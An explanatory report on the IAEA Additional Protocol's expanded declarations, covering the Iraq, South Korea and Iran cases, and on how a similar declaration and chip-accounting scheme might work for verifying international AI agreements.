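# Expanded declarations under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a template for AI

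## What the Additional Protocol is and why Iraq led to it

The Additional Protocol is an agreement by a state to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about much more than the uranium and plutonium it holds. The IAEA is the international body that checks whether civil nuclear programmes stay civil. A state with a protocol describes its nuclear research, the workshops that make certain equipment, its exports of that equipment, the buildings around its nuclear plants and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors also gain wider access to look for things the state left out. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997.

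The Protocol is a possible template for AI because an agreement to limit or monitor AI would face a problem that nuclear inspectors faced in Iraq in 1991. Governments in such an agreement would want to know about chips, data centers and research in one another's countries, but counting the chips a country declares would not show whether it had others.

### The fuel cycle and the material in it

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in most reactors and in a bomb. Mills extract uranium from ore as a concentrate, and conversion plants purify it and turn it into a gas. Enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, or about 90 percent for a typical weapon. Fabrication plants make the enriched uranium into fuel. Inside a reactor, part of the uranium-238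 turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel. This whole chain, from the mines to the waste stores, is the nuclear fuel cycle. Enrichment and reprocessing are its sensitive steps because either can produce weapon material.

In safeguards law, nuclear material means source material, such as natural uranium and thorium, or special fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, as defined in the IAEA's Statute. Centrifuges, magnets, blueprints and empty buildings are not nuclear material, even when they are clearly intended for enrichment.

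### A system for checking what states declared

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China). It obliges every other party to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A committee of IAEA member states drafted a model agreement for these safeguards between June 1970 and March 1971. The IAEA published it as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153), and the official version dates from June 1972. Agreements that follow this model are called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

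*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US, traces the design of these agreements to the belief that getting nuclear material was the hardest part of making a bomb. The negotiators therefore concentrated on ways to verify holdings of the material and to notice in good time if any went missing. A state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the accounts at "strategic points", which are places in each facility that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance. According to the Brookhaven history, this worked, and up to 2010 no state had diverted a significant quantity of declared material under such an agreement.

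Specialists call a state's declaration correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can confirm that every declared item is accurate without discovering what the state omitted.

On paper the 1972 agreement covered both, since its first two paragraphs give the IAEA the right and the obligation to see that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. But the procedures in the second half of the text were much narrower, and limited routine inspections to the strategic points of declared facilities. To go further, the Director General had to request a special inspection, which came to look like an accusation and seemed to require a compelling case before the Board. By early 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, at the government's own request.

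The IAEA also did not search open sources systematically for signs of hidden work. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this may be because people assumed that member states' intelligence services would notice a secret programme and report its location. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, some governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for a secret Iraqi centrifuge programme. They did not pass the evidence to the IAEA, possibly because it did not identify a particular place that inspectors could have asked to see.

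### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA rights there far beyond those in any safeguards agreement, and inspectors used them to uncover a large nuclear weapon programme.

Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium at once. It had built a working plant for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. Iraq was also developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. Until 1987 it had worked on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and it did some research on chemical enrichment. Iraqi engineers were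 working on the weapon itself at the same time.

The most awkward discovery for the IAEA was at Al Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center near Baghdad. Iraq had declared three facilities there, two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory, and these were under safeguards. In other buildings across the same site, which Iraq had never declared and no IAEA inspector had ever visited, Iraqi scientists

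- separated plutonium from uranium that they had irradiated without reporting it,
- converted uranium oxide into metal and into the compounds that enrichment requires,
- built, tested and ran EMIS equipment,
- worked on neutron initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb.

Some of this went on next door to the buildings under inspection. The inspectors had routine access only to the strategic points, and they overlooked nothing they were entitled to see.

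Iraq had larger undeclared plants elsewhere in the country. Al Jesira was for uranium conversion, Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat for EMIS, Al Rashdiya for centrifuge development, Al Furat for a production-scale centrifuge plant, and Al Atheer for work on the weapon. Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya were already operating with nuclear material by the time of the war.

Iraq violated its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the IAEA's member states were startled by how much of the programme the agreement had not required Iraq to declare. Raw uranium is one example. Iraq imported large amounts of uranium concentrate from Niger and Portugal, declared them properly and did not misuse them. It also produced more than 100 tons of concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it to Al Jesira. Under the 1972 model, most safeguards procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so Iraq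 did not have to tell the IAEA where it made this concentrate or how much it made. Researchers at Al Tuwaitha used another gap in the rules, supporting the secret work with material that was exempt from safeguards because the quantities were small.

The timing rules left another gap. A state had to submit the design of a new facility no later than 180 days before introducing nuclear material there. Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer were at an advanced stage of construction but had not reached that deadline, so Iraq had no firm obligation to tell the IAEA that they existed.

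Iraq's enrichment programme also included work that involved no nuclear material. EMIS needs machined magnet poles, ion sources, graphite collectors and specialised power supplies. Centrifuges need rotors, and stands on which to balance and test them. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that this work was so specialised that the IAEA would have had good reason to suspect a hidden enrichment effort if it had known about it. Iraq had no duty to report the work. Foreign suppliers had no duty to report what they provided, which included equipment and designs for Iraq's conversion plants, high-voltage power supplies for EMIS, and centrifuge parts and whole assemblies.

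A longer list of things to declare would not necessarily have exposed Iraq, because a state that is ready to break one agreement can also leave things off a longer form. But a longer form gives outsiders more to compare, and some entries are one state's evidence about another, such as a supplier's report of an export. The IAEA would also have needed a way to follow up on a suspicion. At least one member state suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, and the first inspection team to arrive afterwards had instructions to look there for centrifuge enrichment, which was the wrong method. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up the same tip a year earlier, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

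### North Korea and South Africa

Two other cases in the same years required the IAEA to check in practice whether a state's declaration was complete. One was North Korea, whose safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Its government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and had the particles analysed, a technique called environmental sampling. The results indicated several campaigns. US satellite images then showed two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. North Korea refused a special inspection of them, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The IAEA had therefore detected an incomplete declaration under the 1972 rules, helped by the fact that the suspect places were all at or beside the declared facilities at Yongbyon. However, it could not make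 North Korea open them.

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. It cooperated with inspectors, who could go to any relevant location and interview former managers and workers. They found nothing to suggest that the country's declared inventory was incomplete. The experience persuaded the IAEA that, with enough access and information, it could reach a reasonable conclusion about whether a country's declaration was complete.

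### From Iraq to the model text, 1991 to 1997

IAEA Director General Hans Blix told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1991 that safeguards inspections needed "sharper teeth". The IAEA's staff, its Secretariat, began with what it could do under existing agreements. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections but said it expected them to be rare. That year it also addressed the 180-day rule by asking states to send design information from the time they decided to build a facility. In 1993 it adopted a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment.

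Programme 93+2 followed, so named because it began in 1993 and was due to last two years. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), a report from the Director General to the member states, the programme had to evaluate the technical, financial and legal aspects of a set of measures and present proposals early in 1995.

In June 1995 the Secretariat divided the measures into two parts by legal basis. Part 1 contained those it believed it could carry out under existing authority, such as environmental sampling at places inspectors already had the right to visit. The Board let it go ahead with these, subject to consultation with the states concerned. By the end of June 1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive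 material) in 26 states. Part 2 contained the measures that required new authority, and it became the Additional Protocol.

The Secretariat circulated discussion drafts in December 1995 and February 1996 and a formal proposal that May. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the second volume of the Brookhaven history, reprints the proposal's three annexes: a legal analysis of which measures needed new authority, an annotated outline of what states would declare, and a draft protocol. The US had wanted states to report on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and other uses, and the Secretariat had once proposed to verify certain imports, but both ideas had been dropped by the time of the draft.

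On 14 June 1996 the Board passed the draft to a committee open to all member states, called Committee 24 because it was the twenty-fourth the Board had created. The committee met on 2–4 July and 1–11 October 1996 and on 20–31 January and 2–4 April 1997, and agreed on a text at the last session. The sessions covered 29 days in all and followed five years of studies, field trials and Board meetings. The Board approved the text on 15 May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540.

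The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) covers most of the ways Iraq hid its nuclear work. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site and let inspectors go anywhere on the site. It must also report uranium mines and concentration plants, material exempt from safeguards, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of listed equipment, and each export of it.

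### Why states agreed

Nearly everyone accepted that safeguards needed repair, but the burden would fall unevenly. States without nuclear weapons but with large nuclear industries worried about expense and intrusion. Many developing countries feared that the IAEA would fund inspections by cutting the technical assistance it gave them. A few states outside the NPT mainly wanted assurance that the new measures would not apply to them. The nuclear-weapon states, which did not expect to bear much of the burden at home, tended to favor the strictest measures.

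Rosenthal and colleagues put US leadership, with support from the top of the US government, first among the reasons for success. The US Department of Energy paid for their work, which is a reason for some caution. But they support this ranking with the researcher Oliver Meier's account that Germany stalled and opposed some of the measures until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl, after which the German government set its economic objections aside. They also credit Blix's persistence, the Secretariat's technical work, and the willingness of cost-conscious states to compromise.

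Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the Board could not have approved the Protocol if the five nuclear-weapon states had not declared themselves willing to accept measures from it. Otherwise, the other states would have taken on a new burden that the most advanced nuclear powers did not share. How much each of the five accepted varied widely.

Several circumstances made it easier for states to agree on the Protocol. Iraq had just lost a war and could not influence the IAEA's deliberations, while North Korea was a continuing reminder of the danger. There were also encouraging developments. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, China and France joined in 1992, and Argentina and Brazil were setting up a joint agency to inspect each other. States still had to compromise, so the Protocol's equipment lists omit dual-use items entirely and exporters' reports are not systematically verified.

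Negotiators of an AI agreement can copy some of this, such as the years of field trials and the early offer from the most powerful states. They cannot arrange for a proven violator, like Iraq, that has no say in the result. The Protocol also built on an inspection system that was already two decades old, and AI has nothing comparable.

### Which states have a protocol

Concluding a protocol is voluntary. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that concludes one must accept all the measures in the model. Nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept, and other states may accept some of them. On 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had a protocol in force. Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements, and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item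 5(c)* (2026), Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, which would raise the total to at least 146.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that, at the end of 2024, had a comprehensive agreement in force but no protocol. Most have little nuclear industry to describe. The number of states with substantial nuclear activities but no protocol has always been small and has hardly changed. Rosenthal and colleagues counted only six non-weapon states in the NPT that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico's protocol took effect in 2011. The other five still had none in force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists every state's status.

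Algeria, Belarus, Iran and Malaysia have at least signed a protocol. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela are not on the list. In September 2026 the European Union again urged Syria to conclude a protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that Saudi Arabia has been negotiating a nuclear deal with the US that would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Iraq exploited much the same restriction at Al Tuwaitha.

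Iran signed its Additional Protocol in December 2003, began applying it provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Its dispute with the IAEA has since shifted to material that Iran declared under its comprehensive safeguards agreement. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the declared facilities that military attacks had struck in June 2025, and that they could not verify 440 kg of declared highly enriched uranium. For now, the IAEA cannot confirm even that Iran's declaration of this material is correct.

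## How an expanded declaration works and what it has revealed

An expanded declaration is the information a state must provide under Article 2 of the Protocol, by the deadlines in Article 3. The table condenses both articles from the IAEA's model text. In the last column, "180 days" means within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, and "15 May" means a yearly report on the previous calendar year. A site is the area around a nuclear facility, within a boundary that the state draws. The Protocol's Annex I lists manufacturing activities, such as making centrifuge rotors, and its Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export a state must report.

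| Item | What the state declares | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material in which the state is involved | 180 days, then 15 May |
| 2.a.(ii) | Extra operating information on nuclear facilities, if the IAEA and the state agree on it | As agreed |
| 2.a.(iii) | Every building on each site, with a map | 180 days, then 15 May |
| 2.a.(iv) | The scale of each Annex I manufacturing activity | 180 days, then 15 May |
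| 2.a.(v) | Uranium mines, and uranium and thorium concentration plants | 180 days, then 15 May |
| 2.a.(vi) | Larger stocks of source material not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, and trade in it for non-nuclear uses | Stocks: 180 days, then 15 May. Trade: 15 May |
| 2.a.(vii) | Nuclear material exempt from safeguards | 180 days, then 15 May |
| 2.a.(viii) | Certain waste on which safeguards have ended | 180 days before further processing; changes of location by 15 May |
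| 2.a.(ix) | Exports of Annex II items; confirmation of imports if the IAEA asks | Exports: within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Imports: within 60 days of the request |
| 2.a.(x) | Approved ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | 180 days, then 15 May |
| 2.b.(i) | Private research without nuclear material on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste | 180 days, then 15 May |
| 2.b.(ii) | Activities near a site that the IAEA thinks may be linked to it | On request |
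| 2.c | Clarification of anything above | On request |

A state with no changes to report in May has to say so. This makes it harder to hide a change by staying silent, because the state would have to make a false statement in writing.

The reporting timetable is slow. If a workshop starts making centrifuge rotors in January 2027, the state does not have to declare it until 15 May 2028, more than sixteen months later. That delay may be tolerable for enrichment plants, which take years to build, but it would be long for a new AI data center.

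### How the IAEA compares entries

States do not have to follow the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), but nearly all those that declared before 2004 used the original 1997 version. Under the guidelines, each declaration and each entry in it has a number, so "3-21" means entry 21 of declaration 3. A reference column links an entry to others about the same place or project. Addresses must be exact enough for analysts to work out where declared locations are relative to one another.

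The IAEA's analysts compare a state's entries with one another, with other states' declarations and with outside information such as environmental samples or evidence of purchases. For example, if one state reports exporting a listed item, the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm that it arrived. The analysts also have a description of every activity that could lead from raw uranium to weapon material, which the IAEA calls a physical model. They can use it to check whether a state's workshops and imports fit its declared nuclear programme or would support something else.

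The guidelines illustrate all this with 23 specimen declarations from a fictional state, Ruritania. One building at its nuclear research center, RA-18, turns up in several of them:

- In the site declaration (3-21), RA-18 is a one-floor enrichment development center of 1,070 square meters. A government laboratory, the Advanced Projects Agency, leases about a third of it.
- In the research declaration (2-1), the same agency is just beginning a study in RA-18 of whether a laser method for separating other isotopes could enrich uranium. It expects to finish at the end of 2003.
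- In the manufacturing declaration (5-1), a company called Rotating Machines makes centrifuges in RA-18 for a small pilot enrichment plant on the same site. It can make about 200 a year and has made 20 in the period.
- In the ten-year plan (9-2), the agency intends to test the laser method at laboratory scale between 2003 and 2006, depending on the results of its studies.

The IAEA's guidelines do not specify how an analyst should use these entries, but several checks are possible. If Ruritania left the centrifuge workshop out of its manufacturing declaration, the site entry would refer to an entry 5-1 that did not exist. If Rotating Machines reported making 200 centrifuges and inspectors found only 20 installed in the pilot plant, the other 180 should be in storage or listed in Ruritania's quarterly export reports. If a foreign supplier reported sending a dozen lasers to RA-18, an analyst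 could ask why a study of two commercial laser systems needed so many.

Two of the specimen declarations seem inconsistent. In its first annual update (declaration 14), Ruritania reports that the agency has expanded its work in RA-18 and now leases half the building, about 180 square meters more than before. The expansion came within three months of the date on which the study was "just beginning". But in the research update sent on the same day, Ruritania reports no change to the project in RA-18. The agency may have needed more offices, or it may have started its laboratory tests two years early. The IAEA could ask Ruritania for clarification under Article 2.c.

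Cross-references work best against a state that is careless or whose ministries do not talk to each other. A careful government could describe RA-18 as a warehouse, leave out the research and manufacturing entries, and submit a declaration with no internal contradictions.

An AI declaration could use almost the same numbering scheme, since nothing about it is specific to nuclear technology. A data center, the chips in it and the research that uses them could each have an entry that refers to the others.

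### Complementary access

The IAEA calls visits under the Protocol complementary access, because they add to the routine inspections of declared nuclear material. Article 4 forbids it to "mechanistically or systematically" verify the expanded declaration, so inspectors do not work through the list ticking off entries. What they may do depends on the place:

- Inspectors may go to any place on a site "on a selective basis" to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. The same applies to declared mines and to the declared locations of source material, exempted material and waste. They do not need a prior suspicion.
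- They may visit a decommissioned facility to confirm that it really is out of use.
- They may visit research and manufacturing locations outside a site only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it.
- The same condition applies anywhere else in the country, and there inspectors must begin with environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter.

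If a state cannot give access to a place in either of the last two groups, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Access therefore depends heavily on where a site's boundary lies. Inspectors could enter Ruritania's centrifuge workshop without a specific reason because RA-18 is on a nuclear site. If Rotating Machines moved the same work to an industrial estate across the country, inspectors would need a question to resolve before they could visit.

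The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, stating its reasons and planned activities. For a place on a site where inspectors are already carrying out an inspection or checking a facility's design, two hours is enough, and in exceptional cases less. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The state's officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

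If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it must give the state a chance to explain before it asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance. Afterwards, it must tell the state within 60 days what inspectors did, and report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

A state can also ask for managed access, under which inspectors do their work without seeing certain things. Article 7 allows this to keep sensitive nuclear know-how from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The state can flag places where it will want managed access in its declaration. Ruritania, for instance, tells the IAEA that a private machine-tool factory near its research center would want to shroud some of its equipment during a visit. But the arrangements must still let inspectors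 provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on there.

Article 15 requires the IAEA to keep a "stringent regime" to protect the commercial, technological and industrial secrets it receives. The regime includes rules for handling documents, confidentiality conditions for staff employment and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board approves this regime and reviews it periodically. States can send their declarations by diplomatic pouch or as encrypted e-mail attachments.

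### South Korea, 2004

South Korea's protocol took effect on 19 February 2004. Six months later, as it submitted its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had secretly enriched uranium with lasers. By November the IAEA knew of four kinds of undeclared work. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a report to the Board, explains unusually clearly how the agency learned of each.

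| Undeclared work | Scale | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium as feed; 200 mg of product, enriched to 10.2 percent on average and 77 percent at most | South Korea disclosed it with its first declaration, 23 August 2004 |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | 2.5 kg of irradiated depleted uranium; less than 40 mg of plutonium in the solution, by South Korea's estimate | IAEA samples from 1997 onwards; South Korea admitted it on 31 March 2004 |
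| Chemical enrichment, 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide; a very small amount of product, barely above the natural level | The IAEA asked about it after seeing open sources; South Korea declared it on 21 October 2004 |
| Conversion to uranium metal, 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | Partly through inspections after August 2004, since the first declaration left some of it out |

Only the laser experiments came to light through South Korea's first declaration, and the IAEA had already been asking about them. It asked to visit KAERI's laser center in Daejeon in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors visited in March 2004, once the Protocol was in force. South Korea would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its declaration, and it continued to insist that the laser program used no nuclear material.

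In August the government reversed that position, saying it had discovered the experiments only in June and that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It told the IAEA that about 14 scientists took part, authorised only by KAERI's president. Whatever the government knew earlier, by the summer of 2004 it had to describe the institute's research in writing, and it knew that inspectors would follow with sampling kits. The prospect of sampling probably did as much as the written declaration to prompt the disclosure.

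The declaration contributed little to the plutonium finding. In November 1997 the IAEA detected two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. It had introduced this kind of sampling under its existing authority. Because the technique was still new, the IAEA treated the result with caution and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea acknowledged nothing at that point. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in a letter in March 2004, six weeks after the Protocol took effect. Its accounts had listed the fuel assembly used in the experiment as discarded and never irradiated.

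All four activities used nuclear material, and South Korea should have reported them under its 1975 safeguards agreement. Its first declaration under the Protocol helped to expose these breaches of the older agreement.

Sampling and computer modelling supported South Korea's account of the laser experiments, but the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal KAERI had made, because the institute's metal laboratories had been gone since 1994. The plutonium was easier to trace because particles from the 1982 experiment were still detectable fifteen years later. A finished AI training run leaves no such residue in a data center, so inspectors of AI would rely more on records and timely visits.

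The Board closed the matter on 26 November 2004 without a finding of non-compliance. In its published conclusion (IAEA 2004), it called South Korea's failure to report a "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. It added that the case showed the utility of the Additional Protocol, which is fair, although two of the four discoveries began with the IAEA's own samples and reading.

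### Iran since 2021

Iran never ratified its protocol, but applied it from December 2003 to February 2006 and again until February 2021. Since then, Iran has sent no updated declarations and the IAEA has carried out no complementary access in the country, according to the agency's 4 June report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The IAEA says that until Iran applies the Protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

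The clearest practical loss is information about Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors have not entered Iran's workshops for making, assembling and testing them since February 2021, and the IAEA cannot say how many centrifuges Iran now has or whether it is still producing them. The Protocol's lapse is only part of the reason, because Iran had accepted closer monitoring of these workshops under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. But without the Protocol or something like it, Iran has no routine duty to declare a centrifuge workshop.

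Also in February 2021, Iran stopped following the 1992 rule on early design information, which the IAEA still considers binding. As a result, the IAEA has had no early designs for the new reactors Iran has announced.

The most urgent problems in late 2026 fall under Iran's older safeguards agreement. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated Iran's total enriched uranium at 9,875 kg, but it can no longer say how much there is or where it is. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports, citing the IAEA's confidential update of 13 November, that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA that talks about inspections could not go ahead while the US president was threatening further strikes. It also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information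 on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its information confidential.

Article 15 can only partly answer such a complaint, because it governs how the IAEA handles secrets and cannot stop another government from buying them elsewhere. An expanded declaration also gives the locations of nuclear-related sites, so a state that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason not to write one. Governments asked to list their largest data centers may well have the same concern.

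The IAEA knows about one of Iran's enrichment plants almost entirely from a declaration. Iran declared the plant, which is at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the November update quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

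By contrast, the dispute that took Iran back to the Security Council began with uranium traces at undeclared sites. The IAEA investigated the traces for years, Iran never explained them, and they underlie the finding of non-compliance against it (Al-Monitor, 2026). In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council.

The IAEA now has to rely on commercial satellite images for most of Iran's programme. Early in 2026 its analysts noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. They could not see what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA asked to visit, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks.

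## What would play the part of nuclear material in AI

The IAEA knows roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025 because Iran had been declaring it and inspectors had been checking. An expanded declaration supplements an account like this one. No government keeps an equivalent account of AI for others to check, so anyone who wants to copy the Protocol for AI first has to decide what to count.

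According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), a nuclear facility measures all its nuclear material and submits a physical inventory listing. The listing gives the material's type, quantity, form and exact location, and any changes since the last report.

Safeguards agreements also use a unit called the effective kilogram to add up different nuclear materials. According to the US Department of Energy's *Effective Kilogram*, plutonium counts at its full weight, while uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. Ten kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent count as 0.009 effective kilograms, while ten kilograms of weapon-grade uranium enriched to 90 percent count as 8.1, or 900 times as much.

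### Chips, computation or weights

Nuclear material is a good thing to count because inspectors can weigh and measure it, it is scarce in the forms a weapon needs, every nuclear weapon requires it, and nobody can copy it.

AI has three plausible counterparts to nuclear material. One is the AI accelerator, a chip designed or commonly used for training and running large models. Another is the computation a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The last is the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the finished model.

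The main published proposals do not apply these four tests to these three candidates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, comes closest. It compares six things AI developers need (chips, data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and water) by how specialised each is and how much physical space it takes up. Only chips were rated as both relatively specialised and relatively large.

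| | Countable | Scarce | Indispensable | Hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes, in weapon-usable form | Yes | Yes |
| AI accelerators | Yes, one by one | Yes, but less so each year | For large-scale AI, yes | Yes |
| Computation used in training | Only with meters or trustworthy records | As scarce as the chips | Yes, though the amount needed keeps falling | Yes, but the resulting model is easy to copy |
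| Model weights | Only the copies someone declares | Not after release | For running that model, but not for training another | No |

**Chips** are the best candidate. Many have serial numbers, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that it is easier to put verifiable controls on chips than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical. It also predicts that hardware will stay relevant however AI methods change, since every model has to run on hardware. However, it cautions that the best gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

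The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest on scarcity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the world's total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The computing capacity of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

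Unlike uranium, chips can be misused without being moved, a difference that none of the four properties captures. A state that diverts uranium has to take it away from where it was, so the accounts eventually come up short. A company could use a declared cluster for a forbidden training run for three months, and every chip would still be in its rack when the inspectors came to count. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges. Counting them can reveal missing hardware but not the misuse of what remains in place.

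**Computation** would close that gap if inspectors could measure it. It leaves no residue to sample, so they would have to meter a training run as it happened or depend on records. Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which resembles the balance inspectors draw up for nuclear material. The operator declares every job its chips have done, and the jobs have to add up to the total the verifier expects from the number of chips and sensors such as power meters.

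The difficulty is measuring computation precisely enough. A data center running 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the sensors can establish the total only to within 5 percent (a figure chosen for illustration), about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations could be unaccounted for. That is more than a third of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Baker and colleagues accept that small uses could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error, and they limit their scheme to activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

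**Weights** are the finished product of training, and a thief who gets them does not have to repeat it. In that sense they resemble plutonium more closely than chips do. But weights can be copied, so a state could declare one copy, let inspectors examine it, and keep a hundred more without causing a shortfall in the material balance.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that released weights cannot be recalled in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents a draft treaty for halting the most advanced AI development. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025 with more computation than the treaty would allow, and many of these would be openly available. The draft therefore limits further training of such models but does not try to stop people from using them.

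Weights could still serve as evidence in a declaration. Baker and colleagues propose that developers submit them through technology that keeps them secret, so that a verifier could test whether a model came from the training run the developer described. This would check one declared model but would not show how many others exist.

Chips are therefore the best basis for an AI account, partly because the alternatives are so poor. Where the agreement limits what the chips may do, a record of computation would supplement the count of chips. Keeping a stock of chips secret is much harder than keeping a file secret, but probably easier than producing plutonium in secret.

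### Adding up different chips

A chip inventory needs a unit like the effective kilogram, because a thousand old accelerators provide much less computing power than a thousand new ones. Most proposals and databases use the H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the rated speed of one Nvidia H100. To convert a stock of another chip, one divides that chip's rated speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips.

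Here is the conversion for an imaginary data center with four kinds of chip. The figure for Google's TPUv7 comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The oldest chip is invented and performs 330 trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
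| Older accelerator | 600 | 330 ÷ 989 = 0.33 | 200 |
| **All chips** | **4,600** | | **5,500** |

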